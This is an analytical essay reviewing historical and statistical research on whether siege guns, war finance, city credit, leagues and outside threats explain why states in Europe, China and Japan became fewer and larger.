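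The dates matter in explaining the number of states. France absorbed Normandy, Guienne, Burgundy and Brittany between 1450 and 1500, and the Spanish monarchs conquered Granada in 1492 with almost 180 siege guns. Both fit the timing of Rogers's artillery revolution well but came too early for Roberts's revolution. The small states of Germany fit neither account, because most of them survived cannon, fortresses and drill and disappeared only around 1800. Their own walls probably don't explain their survival, since few of them could have matched the defences of a large power.

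### Who owned the guns

Kelly DeVries, a historian of medieval weapons, objected in 1998 that guns could not have given kings such an advantage, because towns and nobles owned them as well. He was right about ownership. The duke of Burgundy, a vassal of the French king, had the best artillery in Europe for a time. Mangini and Petroff use a directory that lists 422 cannon founders in 129 cities, although it runs to 1850 and includes many towns already under a prince's control.

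Rogers's 1993 argument answers much of this. Towns and lords could buy some guns, but in general only the government of a large state could acquire and maintain a siege train. This mattered because attackers needed more guns than defenders. A few guns could help a garrison, as at Breteuil in 1356, when English cannon destroyed a French assault tower. Attackers needed dozens of heavier guns to bring down a strong wall, and the wagons and powder to keep them firing.

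The reply supports the claim about cost but not the stronger claim that kings had a monopoly, which McNeill never made about western Europe. The reply also depends on how much the costs differed. An inventory of the heavy guns that kings, nobles and towns each owned around 1470 would help settle this. If a league of towns could assemble an artillery train as large as the king's, cost alone would not explain why towns lost their independence.

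### What city walls show

Mangini and Petroff tried to measure what happened to small polities once new walls became expensive. In their theory, a single city could rarely afford such walls, and an alliance of cities would have struggled to split the cost. Cities in the interior benefited from fortresses on the frontier whether or not they paid for them, and rich cities preferred to spend the money on themselves. A central government could tax them all and build fortresses where an enemy was likely to attack. A very rich city could pay for its own walls and stay independent, which would help explain why Abramson found that so many small states survived.

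Their main source is a map by the historian Heinz Stoob that records the walls of 6,378 towns between central France and the Polish–Russian border. It gives each wall's type and places it in one of four building periods, the last from 1450 to 1800. They combined it with Abramson's maps of state borders at five-year intervals, and compared walls built before and after 1450.

If towns paid for their own walls, they should have built them more often where stone was cheap. Limestone was a good building stone and an ingredient of mortar, and it was expensive to move. Towns nearer to limestone were more likely to build walls of stone and mortar before 1450, but not afterwards. Mangini and Petroff infer that states had begun to pay for the walls and could bring materials to wherever they needed a fortress.

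The earlier effect was very small, however. In the fullest model, a town ten times as far from limestone was only about one percentage point less likely to build walls. The effect may also have changed after 1450 simply because the new walls relied heavily on earth to absorb cannon fire. The limestone result therefore fits the theory but gives it little support.

The location of the walls is better evidence. For each town, Mangini and Petroff divided the distance to the nearest border by the distance to the centre of its state. This ratio was almost two-thirds lower for walls built after 1450 than for earlier ones. Part of that gap may come from the method, because they used each town's lowest ratio in a period, and the period after 1450 lasted 350 years, which gave borders more time to pass close to a town than the shorter periods before it. Within the later period, where this problem doesn't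 arise, the ratio was about 30 per cent lower for walls that could resist cannon than for simpler ones. In France, the new fortresses clustered along the eastern frontier, where Louis XIV's engineer Vauban built to a central plan, while strong medieval walls had been just as common in the interior.

Finally, they divided the map into half-degree squares and measured the length of border that disappeared in each. The average rose from 49 kilometres between 1190 and 1450 to 87 between 1450 and 1790. The second period was longer, so the yearly rate rose by about a third. Squares where at least one cannon-proof wall was built lost no more border than the others until 1600, but considerably more afterwards.

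Borders disappeared faster where the new defences stood, so stronger defence did not bring a general recovery of small polities. That counts against Quester, and Gennaioli and Voth's work on the cost of war independently supports Bean. But the design was mature by the 1520s, and the delay before borders disappeared is hard to explain if the walls themselves forced cities to merge. Mangini and Petroff suggest that cities gave up their independence only when they faced a real threat, and that the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 was the first to threaten nearly all of them.

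The causation could also run the other way, since rulers built fortresses in places they were already fighting over. At Gravelines, on the Channel coast, for example, Spain strengthened the walls several times, France captured the town in the 1650s, and Vauban then rebuilt the walls. When a town like that changes hands, the old border disappears and the measure records consolidation, even though the number of states hasn't changed.

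## Case histories that do not fit: city leagues, China and Japan

A small polity that could not pay for the new guns and walls could hire soldiers with borrowed money or share the cost with its neighbours. German and Italian towns did both for centuries. China and Japan pose a different problem for the gunpowder argument. China became a single empire more than a thousand years before anyone had gunpowder, and Japanese lords were already building stronger governments when the first European guns reached them in 1543.

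### Hired soldiers and cheap credit

Before the French Revolution, a government could hire a whole army. As Abramson notes in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, a city could engage a Hessian colonel or an Italian *condottiere*, a contractor who brought his own troops, for a single season. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, cites an estimate that Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, whereas the French standing army of the mid-fifteenth century had about 14,000. This comparison exaggerates Genoa's strength relative to France, because a king at war could call up many more men than he kept in permanent service. Revenue is a better measure. In the early fourteenth century, the Della Scala family's lordship in northern Italy collected about 700,000 florins a year, twice as much as the king of England.

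A long war cost more than a year's taxes, so governments also needed to borrow. The political scientist David Stasavage (2015), in *States of Credit*, argues that cities were better at this than kingdoms. According to his *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, public debt in Europe began in city-states, where merchants bought perpetual annuities from governments they controlled. A buyer paid a lump sum and received a fixed payment every year forever. In a compact territory the merchants could meet often and watch how the government spent their money, which Stasavage thinks gave places like Genoa and Cologne an advantage over France and Castile.

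Cheaper credit could give a city a large advantage. Suppose, using invented rates, that lenders charge a city 5 per cent and a king 15 per cent, because kings often default. If each sets aside 10,000 florins a year for interest, the city can borrow 200,000 florins and the king only about 67,000. But a king who could set aside more than 30,000 florins a year could borrow more than the city, even at 15 per cent.

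In the interview *Small States, Big Credit* (Books and Ideas, 2012), Stasavage says that when craft guilds or other groups took power from a city's merchants, the new rulers did not want to pay taxes to service the debt, and credit suddenly became harder to get. The city's size had not changed, which suggests that the merchants' power mattered separately from size. But a revolution might frighten lenders no matter who won. It would be useful to know whether credit recovered in cities where the merchants later returned to power.

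Stasavage doubts that the cost of war explains why independent cities died out, because cities had an advantage in financing it. In an article quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, he suggests that the institutions that first helped cities grow later made their economies stagnate. The cities with the best credit often had the most closed governments, and some became what he calls "rentier republics", which lived on interest and resisted new kinds of business. This is compatible with Bean's argument, since a stagnant city would find it especially hard to pay rising defence costs. The two explanations differ over thriving cities, which Bean would also expect to disappear if they were small enough.

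### Leagues that could not act as one

Towns that pooled their soldiers could beat powerful rulers. In 1377 a league of southern German cities defeated both the count of Württemberg and the emperor Charles IV, who had sided with the count. By 1385 the combined Rhenish-Swabian League had about 89 towns, and the Swabian League could field more than 12,000 infantry. The Swabian League still lost at Döffingen in 1388, partly because the towns had given no one the power to move their combined force.

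The Hansa, a league of 160 to 200 trading towns that dominated commerce in northern Europe, often had trouble getting its members to fight. When it went to war with the Danish crown in 1360, it could not compel every town to take part. It also could not tax the towns directly, and its harshest penalty for refusing to pay was expulsion. It once briefly expelled even Lübeck and Hamburg, its leading members.

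Spruyt explains the problem as free-riding. Suppose every florin spent on a common war brings in 5 florins of extra trade, spread evenly over 100 towns. The towns do well if they all pay, but each florin a town pays brings that town only a twentieth of a florin, so it does better to let the others pay.

The league had similar trouble keeping its word to foreigners. Its Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England in 1437, yet the league insisted they should have the trading privileges England had granted in return. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of members so they could tell which ships had a right to those privileges. The league refused because it feared England would bargain with the towns one at a time. When England complained of piracy, the league replied that it had no control over individual towns.

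Spruyt concludes that territorial states displaced the city leagues because a king could stop his subjects from free-riding, standardise money and law, and make promises that foreigners believed. He gives less weight to size and to defeat in battle. The Hansa declined slowly without a decisive defeat, and the Dutch Republic became a leading power in the seventeenth century with about 1.5 million people, no more than Venice had. He thinks small states lasted partly because other rulers accepted any government that had clear borders and could speak for its people. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes would not recognise the Hansa, but they allowed Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck to take part as separate cities.

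The Dutch Republic is an awkward example for Spruyt because it was also a league, whose seven provinces kept their own assemblies and voted their own taxes. But seven provinces could watch one another more easily than the Hansa's 160 towns could, and Holland alone paid over half of the common budget. Spruyt's theory expects less free-riding where a group is small or has one dominant member, so it allows for the Dutch case. The Hansa's failure is therefore weak evidence against alliances in general.

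The end of the Hansa is also weak evidence that small polities could not survive. In Abramson's data, the towns are the states and the Hansa is an organisation they belonged to, so its end did not remove any polities.

### How Qin conquered its rivals without gunpowder

The states of ancient China had even more reason than the German towns to fight together, and they failed in much the same way. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Victoria Hui compares their wars between 656 and 221 BC with those of Europe between 1495 and 1815. The Chinese wars ended with the state of Qin ruling all the others.

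For three centuries, Chinese states had checked each other's expansion much as European states did. When Chu, a large southern state, pushed north, an alliance led by Qi stopped it in 656 BC, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overextended itself, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. When Wei attacked its neighbours in the middle of the fourth century, Qi intervened and defeated it.

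Qin was then a fairly weak state in the far west. From 356 BC its rulers adopted reforms that other states, especially Wei, had tried, and carried them further. They gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything a household produced above subsistence. They replaced nobles with appointed officials, who governed down to the village level, and introduced universal conscription. Victorious soldiers received land, honours and servants, and deserters faced torture or death.

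In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Boulding's gradient implies that distance should have weakened Qin's armies as they marched east. Qin reduced this problem by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign.

Qin's neighbours knew that they could combine against it, and diplomats urged them to. But they responded jointly only eight times to Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three won without doing it lasting damage. The six other leading states also kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Each wanted its neighbours' land, and until 284 BC it was not obvious that Qin was more dangerous than Qi. Even in 279 BC, when Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without being attacked from behind,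 Zhao agreed.

Qin also broke up alliances by deceit. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu did so, but Qin handed over only six *li*. In 247 BC an allied army under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance against Qin formed again.

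Hui (2010), in *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe*, calls the European outcome "the exact opposite" of the Chinese one. She thinks balancing held in Europe because would-be conquerors there were less ruthless in dividing their enemies and had weaker governments. They relied on mercenaries, loans and the sale of public offices, which Hui calls "self-weakening expedients" because they produce an army quickly but leave the ruler with debts and less control over his forces. If she is right, hired soldiers and borrowed money helped keep Europe divided into many states, both by letting a city like Genoa defend itself and by leaving the great kings too weak to conquer everyone else.

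The main difficulty with this explanation is that a reform can look like a source of strength simply because the state that adopted it won. Wei reformed before Qin did, but still lost. An independent measure, such as the share of men each state could conscript, would make the theory easier to test. The theory also explains the first unification better than the later ones, because one unusually ruthless state cannot account for every unification. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, only fifteen years after its victory, but the Han dynasty soon reunited China, and other dynasties did so after later divisions.

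### Threats from one side or from several

Between AD 0 and 1800, a single government ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for a total of 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that the difference came from the direction of outside threats. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where mounted nomads could raid and retreat across grassland that Chinese armies could not hold. Mountains, rainforest and sea protected the other sides. Europe's invaders were usually less dangerous, but they came from several directions: Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and Magyars and later Mongols from the east.

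In their model, taxpayers live along a line and enemies attack at one end or both. An army weakens with the square of its distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its strength. A simplified example, with invented numbers and no rivalry between the states, shows why the direction of attack matters. Suppose two states each tax half of the line and collect 150. If an enemy of strength 14 attacks one end, the state there needs an army that costs 14², or 196, and goes bankrupt. An empire that taxes both halves collects 300 and can pay for the same army, with its capital near the threatened end.

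Now suppose that enemies of strength 10 attack both ends. Two separate states each spend 100 and survive. If an empire has its capital in the middle, its army loses strength on the way to either frontier. If the army loses half, it needs a strength of 20 at the capital, which costs 400, and the empire goes bankrupt. An army that loses a fraction f on the way has to start with a strength of 10/(1 − f), so one empire is cheaper than two states only if f is below about 0.29. An empire could keep a second large army at the far frontier, but Ko and colleagues argue that empires with two comparable military centres tended to split.

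The model leaves out alliances. Under a one-sided threat, the sheltered state could help pay for the exposed state's army, and their combined 300 would cover the cost of 196 without a merger. So a one-sided threat favours an empire only where the sheltered state cannot or will not pay its share voluntarily, which was also the Hansa's problem.

To test the theory, Ko and colleagues compared the number of nomad attacks in each decade from 220 BC to 1839 with whether China was united. There were about 2.5 attacks per decade on average. Each extra attack was associated with a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the probability that China was united in the same decade, and a rise of about 2 points in the next. Because unity tends to persist, they calculate a long-run rise of 6.3 points per extra attack, or 8.3 with another method.

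This estimate is fragile because it magnifies a small difference between the fall and the rise. The same calculation gives only about 1.6 points for the version with the most controls. In that version, the presence of a large nomad empire was also associated with a 10-point higher probability of unity in the same decade. Ko and colleagues read this as further support, but Chinese unity could instead have encouraged nomad empires to form, since a united China gave nomad leaders a richer target and a reason to combine.

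Ko and colleagues rely on historical evidence for Europe because nobody has counted its states decade by decade. The Carolingian empire broke up while Vikings, Magyars and Muslims attacked it from different sides, which fits the theory. Rome had held together for centuries despite enemies on several frontiers, which they attribute to an early military superiority that its rivals later eroded. After the eleventh century the Viking and Muslim threats to western Europe receded, and in their view the existing divisions persisted. The Ottoman advance after 1400 brought a strong threat from one direction, and eastern Europe consolidated as the advance continued.

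In *Comparative analysis of the international systems of Ancient China and Modern Europe*, Vidal Pérez (2024) puts more weight on geography and on Europe's political fragmentation, which he thinks allowed the balance of power to prevent an empire. None of these explanations of the difference between China and Europe depends on gunpowder.

### Why Chinese guns did not break Chinese walls

The Chinese invented gunpowder but did not develop the huge siege guns that appeared in fifteenth-century Europe. In The Page 99 Test's *Tonio Andrade's Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade attributes this to China's city walls, which were about ten times as thick as medieval European ones and had been since long before guns existed. Even the most powerful European siege guns would have done them little damage, so gunners had no good reason to build such weapons. A review on Bookish Asia adds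 that the walls' tamped-earth cores absorbed the force of a shot, while their sloping faces helped deflect it. European engineers arrived at a similar design when they replaced high stone walls with low earth-backed ones.

If Andrade is right, the kind of wall a region already had influenced the kind of gun it developed, so the usual story has part of the causation backwards. Chinese armies began using Portuguese cannon against fortifications in the mid-sixteenth century, but by then China had been united for nearly two hundred years.

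The Ming dynasty took power in China in 1368, half a century before European guns could reliably break walls, and its early guns were small weapons for use against people. This is a problem for *Gunpowder Empires* (2016), which includes China, "in a considerably modified fashion", among the places that central authorities united by monopolising artillery.

China's city walls are also a problem for Quester's argument that strong defence keeps small units independent, because they should have made Chinese cities very hard to hold in one empire. But a wall protects whoever commands the garrison. In a united China the commander was normally an official whom the emperor could dismiss, whereas in medieval France he was often a lord who had inherited the castle.

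### Guns and government in Japan

Japan comes closer to an experiment, because guns arrived there already developed and on a known date. In 1543 a ship carrying Portuguese traders took shelter from a storm at the island of Tanegashima. The local lord bought two matchlock muskets and told a swordsmith to copy them. Over the next sixty years Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu brought Japan's warring domains under one government. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, gives guns an important role in these wars. In 1947 the historian Delmer Brown credited firearms with almost all the military changes of the period.

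Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, argues that stronger government came first. If guns had produced the new armies, those armies should have appeared well after 1543, since muskets took decades to spread. But he finds that the changes began soon after the Onin War of 1467–77, which left the shogun, the military ruler in Kyoto, with little authority. Regional lords, the *daimyo*, then built compact domains. They issued law codes, surveyed farmland for tax, and increasingly paid their followers in rice instead of land. They also moved these followers into castle towns, where the daimyo could watch them. Villagers who wanted protection from local warriors turned to the daimyo and supplied them with foot soldiers.

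Morillo thinks good infantry depends on good government. Foot soldiers can withstand a cavalry charge only if each man trusts his neighbour not to run, and strangers usually learn that trust through drill and experience. Somebody therefore has to assemble them and pay for their upkeep while they train. A mounted warrior could learn his skills at home, at his family's expense. The daimyo Asakura Toshikage, who died in 1481, advised his heirs that a man with a sword worth 10,000 cash would not defeat a hundred men with spears worth 100 cash each.

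Armies in the Onin War numbered roughly 1,000 to 5,000 men. By the 1550s a single domain could raise 10,000 or more, although even Nobunaga's forces still made very limited use of muskets in 1560. Cannon mattered less than muskets. The largest Japanese-made cannon fired eight-pound shot, and Nobunaga did not begin the first castle designed to resist guns until 1576, when armies were already large.

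This evidence is fairly strong on the origin of the new armies, though the firmest figures for large domain forces come from the years just after 1543. It is much weaker on unification. Japan was still divided in 1560, after about eighty years of stronger regional government, and was unified between about 1570 and 1600, when muskets were spreading quickly. The army of one daimyo, Chosokabe Motochika, grew from 7,000 men in the 1560s to 36,000 in 1585. Morillo doubts that a new weapon alone caused such growth, but it may well have helped. Comparing domains that bought muskets early with similar ones that bought them late would show more about the effect of muskets than national dates can.

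Japan's unification was also less complete than it looks on a map. Morillo describes it as the result of federation as much as conquest. By the 1570s the major daimyo were so strong that none could realistically hope to eliminate all the others, and many domains survived under Tokugawa rule with their own governments and warriors. Japan after 1600 therefore resembled Desierto and Koyama's coalition of armed lords more than it resembled France. It stayed at peace for two and a half centuries, until some outlying domains helped overthrow the shogun in the 1860s.

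### Weapons as a sufficient or a necessary cause

Large states did not require gunpowder, since Qin built an empire without it. Gunpowder did not always produce large states either, since hundreds of small German polities survived for more than three centuries after cannon could break castle walls. Ming China is not a test of whether gunpowder produces large states, because it was already united when siege guns became effective.

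Weapons could still be one of several conditions that have to occur together. Siege guns might favour large states only where a government can already collect taxes and keep an army in the field, which would explain why they helped Charles VII of France more than they helped Maximilian of Habsburg. These cases also do not show that weapons other than guns were unimportant. Qin and the daimyo both relied on large numbers of foot soldiers with fairly cheap arms. If only expensive armoured horsemen could have won battles, conscripting farmers would have helped them much less.

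A government that can make its members pay and fight is more likely to be a necessary condition. Qin had such a government, and the Hansa did not. But Hui and Morillo both studied periods in which well-organised states rose to power, and some well-organised states still fell. The Asakura, whose ancestor had preferred a hundred spears to one fine sword, lost their domain to Nobunaga in 1573. Measuring how much organisation or weapons improved a state's chances requires counting the states that disappeared as well as those that won.

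## Statistical tests: did war and new weapons make states larger?

Siena, the Hansa and Qin are well known partly because of how they ended, so a theory that fits them may fit only memorable cases. The political scientist Scott Abramson avoided this problem by mapping every European state, however small, from 1100 to 1790. He concluded that the new weapons did not make the typical state larger. Cederman and colleagues then matched his maps with a list of wars and concluded that war did make states larger. The two studies measured different things, so most of their results are compatible.

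### The size of the typical state

For *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson took two digital atlases and used older maps to add the abbeys, free cities and small principalities they left out. He counts lands that share a ruler as one state, so Bavaria and the Palatinate become one state in 1777, when the Bavarian line of the Wittelsbach family died out and its lands passed to the Palatinate branch.

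The median state, with as many states larger than it as smaller, shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to 290 in 1790, the area of a square 17 kilometres on a side. The average size rose from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, which looks like good evidence for Bean, but a few enormous states pull the average up. For nearly the whole period, at least three-quarters of states were smaller than the average.

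The average is also a poor guide because it rises when existing states take land that no state held before. If states had always covered the same total area, the average could have doubled only if the number of states had halved. In Abramson's data, the number fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, which would have raised the average by 22 per cent. Much of the remaining growth probably came from states taking previously stateless land, as Russia did on its southern and eastern frontiers.

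Abramson also compared Europe's urban core, an arc from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, with the rest of the continent. The number of states rose in both until the early thirteenth century, then kept rising in the core but levelled off elsewhere. Outside the core, the number began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and the average size of states started to grow in the early sixteenth.

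This regional pattern fits Bean's argument better than the overall figures do. Outside the core, states became fewer and larger at roughly the time when siege guns and bigger armies appeared. But the core had the same guns, and the number of states there kept growing, so guns alone cannot have been enough to make states fewer and larger.

### Towns and the climate

Abramson thinks the difference lay in towns, whose merchants could pay for their own defence. To test this, he divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and compared each square's urban population with its number of states. Squares with more townspeople had more states. Towns may have produced small states, but small states may also have been good for towns, or something else may have encouraged both.

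He therefore looked for an *instrumental variable*, something that made towns grow but had no other influence on the number of states. He chose the climate for growing wheat. Over the centuries, slow changes in temperature made some squares better for wheat and others worse. Squares that could grow more grain could feed larger towns, and nobody could change the climate to found a state. If states multiplied where the climate for wheat improved, towns are a likely cause.

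States did multiply where urban population grew. Abramson's estimates run from 0.37 to 0.88, which he reads as the number of extra states in a square when its urban population doubles. This overstates the effect, because his equation uses the logarithm of urban population. If that is the natural logarithm, which he uses elsewhere in the article, a doubling adds only 0.26 to 0.61 of a state. On the lowest estimate, urban population would have to grow fifteenfold to add one state, whereas he says slightly more than two and a half times would be enough. The effect could still be important, because urban population varied enormously between squares.

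The causal argument assumes that climate affected states only through towns, which is open to doubt. Good harvests also made farmland more valuable, so a country lord could feed more soldiers, or divide his land among his sons and leave each with enough to live on. Abramson replies that farmers sold their surplus in nearby towns, so a better harvest would raise urban population, and that his results hold when he controls for income per head. He also calculates that the result would lose statistical significance only if the direct effect of climate were more than about a third as large as the effect of towns.

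That is a reasonable margin, but nobody can measure the direct effect. The test gives fairly good evidence that prosperity led to more states, weaker evidence that towns were the reason, and no evidence about weapons.

### Measuring consolidation

Cederman and colleagues object that the size of the typical state gives too much weight to tiny territories and too little to the great powers. They prefer *territorial concentration*, the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. It equals the sum of the squares of each state's share of the total area.

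The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose ten states each have an area of 10, and one takes most of the others' land, leaving one state of 82 and nine of 2.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 10 | 10 |
| Mean area | 10 | 10 |
| Median area | 10 | 2 |
| Territorial concentration | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Concentration starts at 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. It then rises to about 0.68, because the large state contributes 0.82², or 0.672, and the nine small ones add less than 0.004 between them. The number of states and their mean area do not change. A researcher who looked only at the median area could conclude that states had become smaller, while one who looked at concentration could conclude that one state had almost taken over.

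All these figures are correct, and each suits a different question. Bean argued that small polities could no longer survive, so the natural test of his theory is to count them. Concentration is the right measure of how close Europe came to having a single ruler.

Cederman and colleagues find that concentration rose from 0.09 to 0.23 between 1490 and 1790, while the number of states fell by 18 per cent. Eleven states of equal size would give a concentration of 0.09, and a little over four would give 0.23. This rise and the fall in the median both come from Abramson's maps, so they must be compatible. A few states became very large while most of the others stayed small or shrank.

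Concentration also has a weakness, because squaring the shares makes it very sensitive to the largest state. A state that grows from 10 to 40 per cent of the map by occupying unclaimed land adds 0.15 to the index, slightly more than the total rise over these three centuries. Russia gained a lot of unclaimed land at the edge of the map, so some of the rise may have had little to do with wars between states. Separate figures for Europe without Russia would show how much of the rise came from Russia.

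### Wars and borders

To connect these changes with war, Cederman and colleagues took 346 wars between states from a catalogue of conflicts compiled by the political scientist Peter Brecke. They compared each map with the one from five years earlier to see which land had changed hands. They counted a change as a gain from war if the state that gained the land and the state that lost it had just fought on opposite sides, and counted all other transfers between states as peaceful. This probably understates the importance of force, because a province that a prince gave up when a stronger neighbour threatened him counts as a peaceful transfer.

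They first followed four great powers from 1490. Prussia expanded mainly through war, and its most valuable gain was Silesia, which it took from the Habsburgs. Russia also expanded mainly through war from the middle of the sixteenth century. The Habsburgs gained their early lands largely by marriage, but conquered huge territories from the Ottomans after the siege of Vienna in 1683. France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war, including Corsica, which it bought from Genoa. The French conquest of Normandy was not counted because it happened before 1490, so we can learn little from this result about what siege guns did for France in the 1450s.

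Four successful states are a biased sample, so Cederman and colleagues also compared every state with every other state in each five-year period, which gave more than three million observations. Larger states tended to gain land from smaller ones, and did so much faster in wartime. States that had conquered a lot of land conquered more later. Long distances and rough terrain reduced the gains, as Boulding would have expected.

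Some pairs of states may always have been more likely than others to exchange land, perhaps because a rich province lay between them. Cederman and colleagues therefore also compared each pair only with itself at different times, and past conquests still predicted new ones. When they made a similar adjustment to the test of each state's total gains, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that conquest made further conquest easier is good, but not every test supports it.

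The comparison within pairs removes the influence of anything permanent, such as mountains, but not of things that changed over time. If a king reformed his treasury, started a war and won a province, the reform may have caused both the war and the victory. In supplementary tests, large states were more likely to start wars, and the states that started them usually gained the land. Peace treaties recorded most of the wartime gains, so it is fairly certain that this land changed hands as a direct result of war. Cederman and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of war on the whole process, because large states also caused wars.

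The data include no measure of guns, fortresses or any other weapon. The estimated effect of war appears in every century from 1400 and tends to grow over time. New weapons that increasingly favoured large states could explain this trend, but so could better tax collection. The evidence that war enlarged the great powers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that new weapons did.

### Why large states disappeared more often

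One of Abramson's findings does seem to contradict Bean directly. He used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate how a state's size affected its risk of disappearing. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The relationship between size and risk was much the same before, during and after the military revolution.

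Cederman and colleagues repeated the analysis and found the same overall pattern. But when they separated war from peace, they found that small states were much more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime and less likely to disappear in peacetime.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two findings fit together. Suppose every state spends a quarter of its time at war.

| | Chance of disappearing in a wartime period | Chance in a peacetime period | Average chance |
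|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 4% | 1% | 1.75% |
| Large state | 2% | 3% | 2.75% |

War is twice as dangerous for the small state as for the large one. The large state is still more likely to disappear overall, because it is at risk in peacetime and spends most of its time at peace.

Dynastic unions, which Cederman and colleagues mention, may explain why peace was dangerous to large states. In such a union, a kingdom or duchy disappears from the data because its ruler inherits or marries into another. Many of the smallest states were free cities, abbeys and bishoprics, which no family could inherit, so they were probably protected from the most common kind of peaceful disappearance.

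If Bean is right that cannon and new fortresses made small states harder to defend, their risk of disappearing should have risen after about 1450. Abramson looked for such a change in periods of 50 and 100 years and found none. But he combined state deaths in war with those in peace, so a growing wartime danger to small states could be hidden if large states were also merging more often in peacetime. The best test of Bean's argument would track the wartime risk alone, century by century.

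### Whether money won battles

Bean's argument also requires that richer rulers tended to win wars. If poor rulers had won about half their wars against rich ones, small revenues would not have doomed a state. Gennaioli and Voth built a model around this point and tested it with data on battles and taxes.

In the model, two rulers each decide how much tax collection to take over from local lords. The lords resist, and the cost of overcoming them rises with the square of the revenue R that the ruler wants, at a rate c that is higher in divided countries. War then breaks out with probability θ. Each ruler spends his revenue on the war, and the winner collects the taxes of both countries afterwards. The chance of winning follows the same formula as Hirshleifer's contests, with revenue in place of fighting effort. Gennaioli and Voth call the exponent λ the *money sensitivity* of military strength.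 When the two countries are equally divided, each ruler raises:

R = (1/c) × [1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)]

With no danger of war, θ is zero and R is 1/c. The threat of war gives a ruler a reason to raise more revenue, because money improves his chances of winning. It also gives him two reasons to raise less, because a war would consume part of his revenue and the enemy might capture the rest. If the chance of war is 50 per cent, revenue is 25 per cent lower than it would be in peace when λ is 1, and 25 per cent higher when λ is 5. Gennaioli and Voth could prove the existence of this balance only for values of λ up to 1, so for higher values they used a simpler, linear version of the contest, which behaves similarly.

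War can therefore weaken states when money matters little. When money matters more, a united country builds a stronger government, while a divided one may stop trying because it expects to lose. Who attacks also depends on λ. When λ is low, the poorer ruler starts the war because he has a fair chance of winning a rich prize, and war tends to break up large states. When λ is high, the richer ruler attacks, and war tends to enlarge them.

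To test whether revenue came to matter more for winning wars (a rise in λ), Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800 and compared the two sides' revenues. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650, the richer side usually won, and it won more often when its advantage was larger. They attribute the change to the military revolution.

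The evidence for a change around 1650 is weaker than this comparison suggests. Gennaioli and Voth's main regressions could use only 257 of the battles, and when they split the period, 38 fell before 1650 and 215 after it. The estimated effect of revenue was 0.45 in the early period and 0.62 in the later one. They call the later figure highly significant, but it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. The difference between the two estimates is about a third of its standard error, so they cannot show that money became more important. They do suggest that money helped over the three centuries as a whole.

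In the same regressions, a larger population made no systematic difference to who won. This fits Tilly's account of Venice and the Dutch Republic better than a theory in which size itself brings victory. The result is not conclusive, because a large population can also help a state raise more revenue.

The tax records fit the model more clearly. Gennaioli and Voth measured revenue per head in days of an urban worker's wages. In England it rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. After 1650, revenue per head fell from one half-century to the next in a third of cases among divided countries, but in only an eighth of cases among more united ones. In Poland, any member of the noble assembly could block a reform. Its total revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only a twentieth of England's in 1780, and its neighbours eventually divided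 up the country.

These patterns could have other causes, since England also became a great trading nation in the same centuries. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the data fit their theory, not identifying the effect of military technology. They did try to isolate the effect of war by using wars among a country's neighbours, which its own tax system was less likely to have caused. This estimate is about three times as large as the ordinary one. But it is unreliable because neighbours' wars only weakly predicted a country's own wars. A war next door could also change tax revenue by disrupting trade.

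### Cavalry and the first large empires

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who applies mathematical models to history, has studied the spread of fighting on horseback, which began long before gunpowder. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, dividing the land into squares 100 kilometres on a side.

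Each farming square starts as an independent polity. Squares beside the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where nomads raised horses, start with advanced military technology, which slowly spreads outwards. Polities attack neighbouring squares at random. An attacker's strength depends on its size and on how many institutions it has for keeping large groups together, such as a professional civil service. Defenders get a bonus for high ground. If A is the attacker's strength and D the defender's, the chance of success is (A − D)/(A + D). An attacker three times as strong as the defender therefore wins half the time, and a weaker attacker never wins.

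The institutions are burdensome, and squares lose them much more easily than they gain them. They spread mainly when a conquered square adopts them from its conqueror. A large polity without them soon breaks up.

The only effect of military technology in this model is to make a conquered population more likely to adopt the conqueror's institutions, or to be replaced by people who have them. It does not affect who wins. The simulation therefore tests whether more destructive war could have spread the institutions that hold empires together. It does not test whether horsemen gave large armies an advantage in battle, as a test of Bean's or Quester's theory would need to.

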